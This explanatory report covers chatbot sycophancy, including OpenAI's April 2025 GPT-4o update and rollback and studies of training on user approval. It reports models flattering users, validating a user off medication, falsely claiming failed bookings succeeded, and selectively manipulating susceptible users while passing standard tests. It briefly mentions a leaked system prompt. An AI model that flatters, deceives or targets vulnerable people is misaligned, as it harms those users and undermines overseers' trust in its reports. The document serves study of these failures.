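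xAI also did not always treat its own limits as binding. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the company's August 2025 risk framework capped the dishonesty rate at 50%. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company argued that few people would use the model as a general assistant. That may be true, but xAI granted itself the exception. Enforcing a rule against manipulative prompts would require someone outside the product team who could block a release.

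xAI's best-documented restrictions since then concern images. In January 2026, after users had made sexualized pictures of real people, the company limited Grok's image editing, as Agarwal (2026), in *Musk's xAI limits Grok's ability to create images on X after backlash*, reported. Those limits did not cover what a companion says to a user, and it is unclear whether xAI has rewritten Ani's instructions. It may have a commercial reason to leave them alone. In June 2026, Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, described a report that attributed "well over half" of Grok's traffic to adult uses.

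## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that broke the company's own published rule against flattery. In the disputes over Meta's chatbots and Ani, by contrast, the companies had reportedly permitted or asked for the behavior. OpenAI then gave two explanations, the second far more detailed than Microsoft's explanation of Bing Chat. OpenAI's account shows roughly how training came to favor answers that the rule forbade, and why nobody stopped the launch.

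### Launch and rollback

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. It expected the April 2025 update to be "fairly subtle" and said little about it in the release notes.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
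| Friday 25 April | The release is complete, and chief executive Sam Altman announces that it "improved both intelligence and personality" |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving and changes the system prompt late at night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Altman says the rollback is complete for free users and that paid users should follow; OpenAI publishes its first explanation late that night |
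| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its second, longer explanation |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's second explanation. VentureBeat gave the date of the first, and Fortune reported Altman's posts about the rollback. The New York Times reported Altman's announcement of the update in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

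OpenAI changed the system prompt first because it could do that quickly. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt from before and after the change. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the earlier version included the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", and the later one included the instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI had not confirmed the leak when Willison (2025) wrote *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, but he decided to believe it because OpenAI had not denied it. Aidan McLaughlin, one of OpenAI's model designers, did write on X that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects", according to Georgetown Law.

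The old prompt therefore probably made the flattery worse. But OpenAI then replaced the whole model, which suggests that the new prompt had not fixed everything. That August, OpenAI wrote that system prompts affect a model's answers less than training does.

### Replies that went beyond praise

OpenAI acknowledged that the model had pleased users by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". The suggestion to invest $30,000 in a joke business would be an example of urging an impulsive action if the user had been serious.

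Other replies were more dangerous. One user wrote that they had stopped taking their medications and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them "for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully". The message suggested possible psychosis, but ChatGPT treated the signals as real. Another user reported that, after an hour of conversation, ChatGPT began insisting that the user was a divine messenger. Georgetown Law's brief includes both cases.

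*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a test that Bloomberg reported. Someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. This reply is weaker evidence of sycophancy because the user explicitly asked for encouragement, which OpenAI's rule allows. It mostly shows that the model failed to recognize a dangerous request.

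The same article describes a user who complained that ChatGPT had become too sycophantic. ChatGPT replied that noticing this meant the user was "operating at a higher level of self-awareness than most". The exchange was harmless, but the flattery is hard to blame on the user, who had just objected to it.

### How the training changed

OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one model. For this update, the adjustments included better use of user feedback and memory, and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own.

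One of the adjustments added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had good reason to try this, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because people may give it to an answer that is right or merely pleasant. OpenAI wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", but it called this an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It has not explained what the primary signal measures.

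An illustration with invented numbers shows how this could happen. The first section's example compared two sets of weights, and this one finds the point at which the preferred answer changes. Let w be the weight on user approval, so that the primary signal gets the rest:

score = (1 − w) × (primary signal) + w × (user approval)

| Answer | Primary signal | User approval | Score when w = 0.2 | Score when w = 0.4 |
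|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The candid answer scores 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering one scores 0.5 + 0.4w, so they tie when w is 0.375. Training pushes the model toward candor when w is below that value and toward flattery when w is above it.

The primary signal can lose influence without anyone turning it down. Suppose it has a strength of 1 and approval has a strength of 0.25, so approval makes up 20% of the total. If engineers raise approval's strength to two-thirds, its share rises to 40% and the primary signal's share falls from 80% to 60%.

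The example also suggests why testing each change separately could mislead OpenAI. Suppose approval starts with an effective weight of 0.2 and three changes each add 0.07. One change brings the weight to 0.27 and two bring it to 0.34, so the candid answer still scores higher. All three bring it to 0.41, and the flattering answer scores higher. Real training is messier, since memory and recent data are not weights in a formula, but individually safe changes can still be unsafe in combination.

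OpenAI was more cautious about the role of memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT use what it has learned about a user in earlier conversations. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory "broadly increases it". A model that remembers someone's opinions has more to agree with but also more information with which to challenge them, so memory could increase or reduce sycophancy.

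OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was much vaguer. It blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" and described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models to apply the Model Spec. A reader might think the company had always trained on this data in the same way. Only the second explanation revealed that the update had added another signal based on that data.

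### Why the review didn't stop it

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's engineers created many versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them down to a handful with the best results for intelligence and safety. The version that did best in A/B tests became known inside the company as HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI said HH's results in the automated tests, including tests of behavior, also "generally looked good".

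The A/B test could not independently check the new reward signal because it partly measured the same thing. OpenAI had trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of ratings to test whether people liked it. In the invented example, the flattering answer gets 0.9 for approval and the candid one 0.4, so the flattering answer would win a test of approval alone whatever the weights were. Daily return rates have a similar weakness, because people come back to a chatbot that flatters them as well as to one that is useful.

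Some of the staff who took part in OpenAI's hands-on sessions, which did not depend on such numbers, reported that this model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI and its employees give different accounts of how clear the warning was.

OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. It also said it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Three of them said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the team created it before the launch, as the article implies, the testers' warning was much more specific than OpenAI conveyed with the word "felt".

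OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Georgetown Law also links to two public sets of test questions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was working on its own test but had not finished it.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against its testers' unease. It launched the model "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", a decision it later called "the wrong call".

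OpenAI described the purpose of these hands-on sessions as catching problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss. Overruling the testers because those other tests looked good defeated that purpose. The decision was easier to defend before the launch than it looks now, because a few employees' taste can be a poor guide to what hundreds of millions of people need, and a company that let its staff veto anything that felt odd might never improve its product. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch long enough to find out what was bothering the testers.

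Georgetown Law connects the launch to a wider retreat from safety work. It cites a Financial Times report from 10 April that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing, and notes that five days later the company removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assesses before a release. These changes are worrying, but there is little evidence that they caused this failure. None of the existing tests measured sycophancy, so more time for them would not have helped much, though it might have given the testers a chance to explain their unease.

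Signs of trouble had also appeared outside the review. In March, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. The users' conversations with ChatGPT took place before HH existed, so the update cannot have been the sole cause of ChatGPT's sycophancy.

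### Which rules the update broke

The update broke the rule on sycophancy. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on whether models follow their developers' specifications, cites the update as an example of behavior the Model Spec prohibits. OpenAI used the milder word "discourages", but its heading for the rule is "Don't be sycophantic".

OpenAI said in a single sentence that its models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec and that it was updating them to bring them "into closer alignment with these guidelines". That caveat is a weaker defense of this update, which moved ChatGPT further from the guidelines, than it might be of a model that had not yet caught up with them.

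The update may also have broken the rule that the assistant must never steer users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own", though this is harder to decide. A model trained to win approval arguably has such an agenda, because neither the user nor OpenAI had asked it to put approval first. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Goldman that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The model's flattery also fits what OpenAI counts as steering, which includes concealing relevant facts. A reply that calls a hopeless business plan genius leaves out the facts that matter most.

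One argument against counting sycophancy as steering is that steering normally implies a particular destination. A sycophantic model will praise one user's plan to leave a job and another's plan to stay, so it mostly endorses what people already intended to do. OpenAI put its rule on sycophancy in a different chapter, on honesty, right after the ban on white lies, and did not mention the agenda rule in either explanation. If all flattery counted as steering, the separate rule on sycophancy would be largely redundant.

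This second reading seems to fit ordinary praise better. It fits less well when ChatGPT went further than the user had, for example by being the first to insist that someone was a messenger from God. It also doesn't explain HH's reported eagerness to prolong conversations, which would have pushed all users in the same direction. A complaint under the agenda rule would have to rely on these kinds of conduct, and would still be much weaker than one about sycophancy.

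Deliberate deception is unlikely, because OpenAI began withdrawing the model just three days after completing its release, and its product team would hardly have wanted the public embarrassment. The evidence fits the explanation that OpenAI had been warned, though perhaps vaguely, and trusted the wrong measurements.

### What OpenAI promised to change

In its first explanation, OpenAI promised to refine its training and system prompts, let more users test models before release, offer a choice of default personalities, and give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction" when using feedback. In the second, it focused on its review process. Its strongest commitment was to block launches over issues such as deception or personality, even when the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was indirect or came from testers' impressions.

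OpenAI did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Focusing on long-term satisfaction is also not a complete remedy, because a user who depends on a chatbot may stay satisfied with it for years.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, a report on the new model's safety tests published on 7 August 2025, describes how the company later measured sycophancy and trained against it. OpenAI scored the model's answers to conversations that resembled real ones and used the score as a reward signal in training, so flattery counted directly against an answer.

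| Model | Sycophancy score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most recent version | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 |

In early A/B tests, OpenAI also checked a random sample of real answers from the fast version. Sycophancy was less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paid users. This measurement is more persuasive than the first because it comes from actual use.

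OpenAI did not publish how often GPT-4o had been sycophantic, so readers can't calculate how much sycophancy remained after the 69% fall. It also used the most recent GPT-4o for the comparison and gave no score for the withdrawn update. Training a model on a measure of sycophancy can teach it to satisfy the measure while remaining sycophantic. Adler had warned in May that a model told not to be sycophantic might instead learn "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious".

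OpenAI acknowledged in the same card that it had not finished its tests for emotional dependency. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI added them to its safety tests that autumn. It also gives results for an update that OpenAI said had reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. The evidence on OpenAI's other promises is more mixed. For example, *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions early feedback from users, but only from selected partners.

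| Promise | Evidence of what OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Block launches over behavior problems | The GPT-5 card gives sycophancy scores, but no score that would have stopped the release |
| Test for sycophancy before launch | OpenAI did this for GPT-5 and published the results |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" phase for some models | Nearly 200 early-access partners tried GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026; it is unclear whether ordinary users could volunteer |
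| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | OpenAI published safety results for its update of 3 October 2025 on 27 October |
| Give hands-on testing more weight | Unclear, because OpenAI has not described a later case in which testers and metrics disagreed |
| Test more of the Model Spec | OpenAI released its Model Spec Evals in March 2026 |
| Offer several default personalities | Users could choose among options such as "candid" and "friendly" by November 2025 |

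The sycophancy tests are the clearest success. The promise to block launches is the most important and the hardest to check, since outsiders would need to know about a model that OpenAI held back, or at least what score would lead it to hold one back. Georgetown Law complained in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. OpenAI partly addressed the first complaint a week later in the GPT-5 system card, but it had still produced all the figures itself.

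### How much the rollback fixed

Many people probably noticed an improvement after the rollback. When a CNN (2025) reporter asked ChatGPT whether she was a god, it offered to explore the idea as a metaphor but said that no evidence supported it literally. One question cannot establish much, and a claim to be a god is easy to reject. A model might reject that claim and still approve of a bad investment or a foolish resignation letter.

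The version that OpenAI restored may have had a milder form of the same problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was an update from late March, known internally as GG. Altman had said in a post that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* identifies the restored model as a version from November 2024, not March. The March date seems more likely, because OpenAI wrote that it had gone back to "the previous GPT‑4o version" and the Times reporters had talked to people inside the company. If the reporters are right, the rollback removed the sycophancy added by the update but left what was already there in March. GPT-4o's sycophancy score that August was nearly three times that of its successor, which also suggests that OpenAI could have reduced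 sycophancy much further.

Others doubted that any quick change could work. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a research group on trustworthy AI at Stanford, told Goldman that targeted fixes might bring small improvements, but that a full remedy would require deeper changes to how developers build and train models. Adler thought the problem was training itself, because nobody yet knows how to give a model exactly the values its developers want. A week after the rollback, Adler argued in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the missing tests were only part of the problem, and asked what they would have shown if OpenAI had run them.

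The GPT-5 results partly support Koyejo. OpenAI got its large reductions by changing how it trained a new model, three months after it changed a prompt and restored an old version. The results are harder to reconcile with the more pessimistic view that developers can do little about sycophancy, at least for the kinds of flattery OpenAI knew how to measure. Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025) reported that Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, said after the rollback that the company was looking for a more "objective" and scalable way to evaluate sycophancy.

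Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, argued that the episode was "far from just being a training methodology problem". OpenAI's goals support his view. By April 2025, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for its product team. An OpenAI spokeswoman defended the measure by saying that people return to a product when it is useful. Better tests can catch a flattering model before launch, but they do not change the product team's goal of increasing return visits.

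That October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four people with access to OpenAI's Slack. His message linked to a list of goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

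## Experiments on training chatbots for user approval

The flattery of April 2025 could have come from an unlucky combination of changes, including a reward signal based on thumbs-up ratings. But if people reliably prefer flattering answers, any company that trains a chatbot on user approval risks the same failure. Researchers had evidence of this before the update, and two large studies published in spring 2026 added much more.

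### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. The models praised an argument more when the user said they liked it. When a user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

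Developers had trained all five models partly on human ratings, so the researchers looked for a cause there. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which raters had marked the better answer of each pair. GPT-4 compared the answers on 23 features, such as how truthful they were and how well they matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature mattered to the raters:

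P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is +1 if answer A shows more of a feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight α measures how much the feature counts, and the function σ turns the total into a probability. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won. But no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters rewarded truthfulness too.

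Developers often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict such ratings and use its predictions as the reward signal. Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 2's preference model on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic answer, one that agreed with the misconception, above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These results are close to a worst case because the researchers had picked the highest-scoring of 4,096 sycophantic answers to each misconception.

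Claude 2 increasingly slanted its feedback and repeated users' mistakes as Anthropic trained it with reinforcement learning, though some of its sycophancy predated this stage. When the researchers instead used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, some kinds of sycophancy decreased. Raters' preferences can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, because raters like both agreement and accuracy.

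### A model that learned whom to manipulate

In the study by Sharma and colleagues, most raters had not been talking with the model themselves. A user who presses a thumbs-up button has just done so, and the conversation may contain a good deal of information about them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model trained on user feedback can learn to use such information to target particular users for manipulation.

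The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already undergone safety training. Other models played the users and rated Llama's replies. After each round, the researchers trained Llama toward the highest-rated replies and away from the lowest-rated ones.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In conversations resembling therapy, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal. In another setting, its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had worked or to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking, "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

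At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by reducing the share of such users to as little as 2%. They gave these users backgrounds suggesting gullibility or too much dependence on the chatbot, and described the others as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful plans only when talking to the susceptible users, and still gave everyone else suitable advice. This happened even when the descriptions didn't say outright that anyone was gullible, so the model could learn to use other clues.

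A calculation with invented ratings shows why training would favor this:

| Model's behavior | Rating from 98% of users | Rating from the susceptible 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.790 |
| Flatters everyone | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.214 |
| Flatters only susceptible users | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.802 |

Flattering every user would greatly lower the average rating, while flattering only susceptible users raises it slightly. That increase looks negligible in the averages, but training adjusts the model based on individual conversations, and flattery triples the rating in a conversation with a susceptible user.

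Standard tests did not detect the manipulation. Williams and colleagues ran the sycophancy tests from the 2023 study and a test for toxic language, and the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as before training. The test questions contained few, if any, of the cues that triggered the manipulation. Even a random sample of real conversations would include only about two susceptible users per hundred. An A/B test that compared average approval would favor the manipulative model.

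Reading the model's reasoning might not have helped either. When the researchers had a similarly trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. The researchers chose settings in which they expected trouble, and they acknowledged that one of the four was unrealistic. They got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, but commercial chatbots are much larger and go through more elaborate training. The study shows that harm can be confined to susceptible users, but it doesn't show that this has happened in a deployed chatbot. By contrast, in April 2025 ChatGPT flattered so many people that complaints spread within days. If it had flattered only 2% of users, OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice.

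### What agreement does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 US participants to find out how sycophantic replies affect people. They published the results in *Science* in March 2026 as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people. The researchers used three sets of examples:

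- On 3,027 general requests for advice, human answers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher.
- On 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the author 51% of the time.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

The 49% appears to be the average of these three results, so it probably means percentage points rather than a proportional increase. A proportional increase cannot be calculated for the Reddit posts, because the human rate was zero by definition.

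In the first and third sets, the researchers also left out replies that didn't clearly take a side. For the typical model, they counted only 885 of the 3,027 replies to general requests. The rates therefore cover only replies that clearly took a side, and a user who asks for advice may often get one that doesn't. The models included GPT-4o and others available in 2025, so newer ones may do better.

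In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their actions. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how ratings from people who got the sycophantic version differed from the others' on a 1-to-7 scale.

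| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Messages to the other person in the conflict showed a similar pattern. Three-quarters of the people who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received endorsement.

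Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic replies, rating their quality 9–15% higher. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the source of the replies 6–9% more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Labeling a reply as coming from an AI made people trust it less but did not make it less persuasive.

The effects are smaller in the live chat, the most realistic experiment. It is also the hardest to interpret, because nobody had established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, and some participants may have been right to stand firm. The study had no neutral reply for comparison, because people often took attempts at neutrality as approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves rather than flattery making them more certain. Participants reported their intentions immediately afterwards,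 so it is unclear whether anyone later apologized or returned to the chatbot.

Even so, users' preference for sycophantic replies matters for training. Users who press a thumbs-up button are rating the quality of a reply, which is roughly what Cheng and colleagues asked them to do, and a model trained on those ratings would learn to endorse what users had done. The other person in a conflict doesn't get to rate the reply. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention that person or consider their perspective, which may be why they reduced people's willingness to make up.

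### How strongly ratings favor agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, which trains its own chatbots, found a fairly weak preference for agreement in the datasets that companies use for training. If people generally preferred sycophantic answers, that preference should be strong. The researchers used a model to score how agreeable each answer was, then checked whether raters had preferred the more agreeable answer in each pair. Sharma and colleagues had used one of the same datasets, HH-RLHF.

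| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of an open website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters often preferred agreement because the user was right, which weakens the idea that people simply want flattery. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model rewarded for agreeing with correct users may learn to agree with users in general.

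The datasets also differed greatly, which the averages don't show. When a user's claim about a moral or personal matter was wrong, Chatbot Arena voters preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment raters preferred the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. Chatbot Arena is probably the closest of the three to a thumbs-up button, since its voters are ordinary users judging replies to their own questions.

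On this evidence, the April 2025 failure was a foreseeable risk of training on user approval, but not a certain result. How much a model learns to flatter users depends on who rates its answers, what the raters are asked to judge and what else the developer rewards.

The risk remains when an automated judge replaces people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. They then trained a small model with scoring rules that either emphasized or suppressed these values. Emphasizing them raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 points, a modest increase given that the values were chosen for this effect. Randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others.

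Information about the user had a larger effect. In tests of 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. OpenAI had found no evidence that ChatGPT's memory broadly increases sycophancy. This result makes such an effect more plausible, but the researchers used synthetic profiles and did not test ChatGPT's memory.

### Training a model to sound warm

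A model can become more sycophantic even if nobody rewards it for approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher changed only the style of the example answers used for fine-tuning.

The researchers took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite them to sound warmer, with more empathy, informality and validation. They told it to preserve each reply's meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: two versions of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o itself.

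All five gave more wrong answers afterwards. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions about common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is hard to reconcile with these averages but may refer to particular models or conditions.

The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who felt down suggested that the Earth was flat, and the warm model offered sympathy and agreed. A companion app is likely to receive many messages from sad users, so the average for plain questions may understate the problem there.

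Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the examples contain. To test whether this explained the errors, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with replies rewritten to sound cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Warmth therefore seems to have caused most of the damage, although the warm and cold replies may also have differed in other ways.

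As in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, common tests showed little sign of the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals in mathematics and at refusing harmful requests, and only the smallest model did worse on general knowledge. System prompts asking for warmth also increased errors, but the increase was smaller and less consistent.

The researchers checked only 50 of the rewritten replies by hand, so the training examples may contain some errors. Adding a sad remark to a trivia question is also rather artificial. Commercial developers may use training that better protects accuracy, but many small companion apps probably use methods as simple as those in this study.

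### Remedies and their costs

Williams and colleagues tried one obvious remedy, mixing ordinary safety examples into the training of their manipulative model. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behavior. They did improve the model's scores on standard tests, so a developer could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the problem was solved.

Removing bad examples helped more, often reducing the harm. The researchers had GPT-4o mini discard conversations in which the model had behaved harmfully, whatever rating the user had given. In the booking setting, however, the filter removed only the behavior it could detect, and training still rewarded user approval. The model stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from making them, which is harder to detect.

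Another approach is to improve the score. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the input of Claude 2's preference model, and used the model to choose among thousands of answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. With the request, the preference model chose sycophantic answers somewhat less often than without it, when it chose them for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. Perfect selection would have reduced that figure to about 25%, so the unmodified preference model often chose a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

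*RLHS* (2025) proposes Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, in which evaluators rate advice only after seeing a simulation of what happens when the user follows it. Someone giving an immediate rating might be pleased to hear that a flight is booked, and find out only at the airport that it isn't. In simulations of three consulting tasks and in experiments with people, this method served users better than immediate feedback and kept their satisfaction high.

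Hindsight works best when the consequences are easy to see. A user would discover a false claim about a booking, but a traveler whom the chatbot talked out of a trip might never learn that the trip was possible. A person who didn't apologize to a friend may never find out how the friend would have responded. *RLHS* acknowledges that a simple simulation may not be enough for complicated situations that develop over a long time.

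For warm models, the training examples may need to include more disagreement. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) reported that warmth training made models easier to trick into harmful answers. Ibrahim and colleagues had found no such weakening on their test. Cheung and Yang rewrote the users' messages to be less agreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies, to show the models examples of staying kind without giving in. They tested this method on four models, mainly to make them safer against misuse. Whether it also makes a model more honest with a sad user is a separate question.

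The largest reported improvement in a widely used product came when OpenAI trained GPT-5 directly against sycophancy. But if the 13% difference in willingness to return holds outside the laboratory, a company that removes flattery may lose some visits.

### When agreement helps

One objection to this research is that warmth and agreement are often good for people. Someone whose father has just died doesn't need a chatbot to question their grief, and a user with a sound plan should hear that it is sound. Some Replika users said it helped to have a companion that didn't judge them. A chatbot that treated every agreement as a fault would be unpleasant and often wrong.

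Bhattacharjee and colleagues take this into account by counting agreement as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Sympathy for a grieving user therefore doesn't count, nor does agreement with a user who is correct. Their automated grader first classifies the user's claim, for example as valid, false, disputed or a personal experience that nobody else can check. It then classifies the reply on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its judgments matched those of most human reviewers in 92% of 299 cases.

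When it is hard to say who is right, a tester can check for sycophancy by changing only the user's stated opinion. Sharma and colleagues did this by having users claim to like or dislike the same argument. A supportive reader might phrase criticism more gently for the person who wrote the argument, but should find the same flaws in it. If the chatbot leaves out those flaws when the user is proud of the work, its reply is sycophantic.

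The *Science* study also suggests that a chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues varied tone and content separately, so some participants read friendly replies that told them they were in the wrong. How right people felt and how willing they were to repair the conflict depended on whether the reply endorsed their behavior, while friendly wording had no measurable effect on either.

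Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth and agreement tend to appear together in training, perhaps because models learn from the writing of people, who often soften the truth to be kind. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies. They have not tested whether either method would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

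## Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work less reliably in long conversations, where parts of the model's safety training "may degrade." The model might recommend a suicide hotline at the first sign of danger but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Cheng and colleagues ended their live chats after eight turns, so their experiment could not have found this problem.

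The same day, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT.

### Microsoft's admission and OpenAI's

Microsoft had admitted something similar in February 2023, after Bing Chat's declarations of love and threats.

| | Microsoft, February 2023 | OpenAI, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | Replies become repetitive, unhelpful or wrong in tone | Replies may break safety rules the model followed earlier |
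| When | Sessions of 15 or more questions | "Long interactions", with no number |
| Cause given | The model loses track of the question or mirrors the user's tone | Safety training degrades, with no reason given |
| Remedy | A limit of 5 turns a session, soon relaxed | Stronger safeguards within and across conversations |

OpenAI admitted to the more serious problem, a failure of safety training, and did not blame users. Microsoft described a lapse in tone and partly blamed users for provoking it. But Microsoft was more specific about when the trouble began, and anyone could check its remedy, a limit of five turns per session, by counting the turns. Outsiders can check OpenAI's remedy only by running their own long tests.

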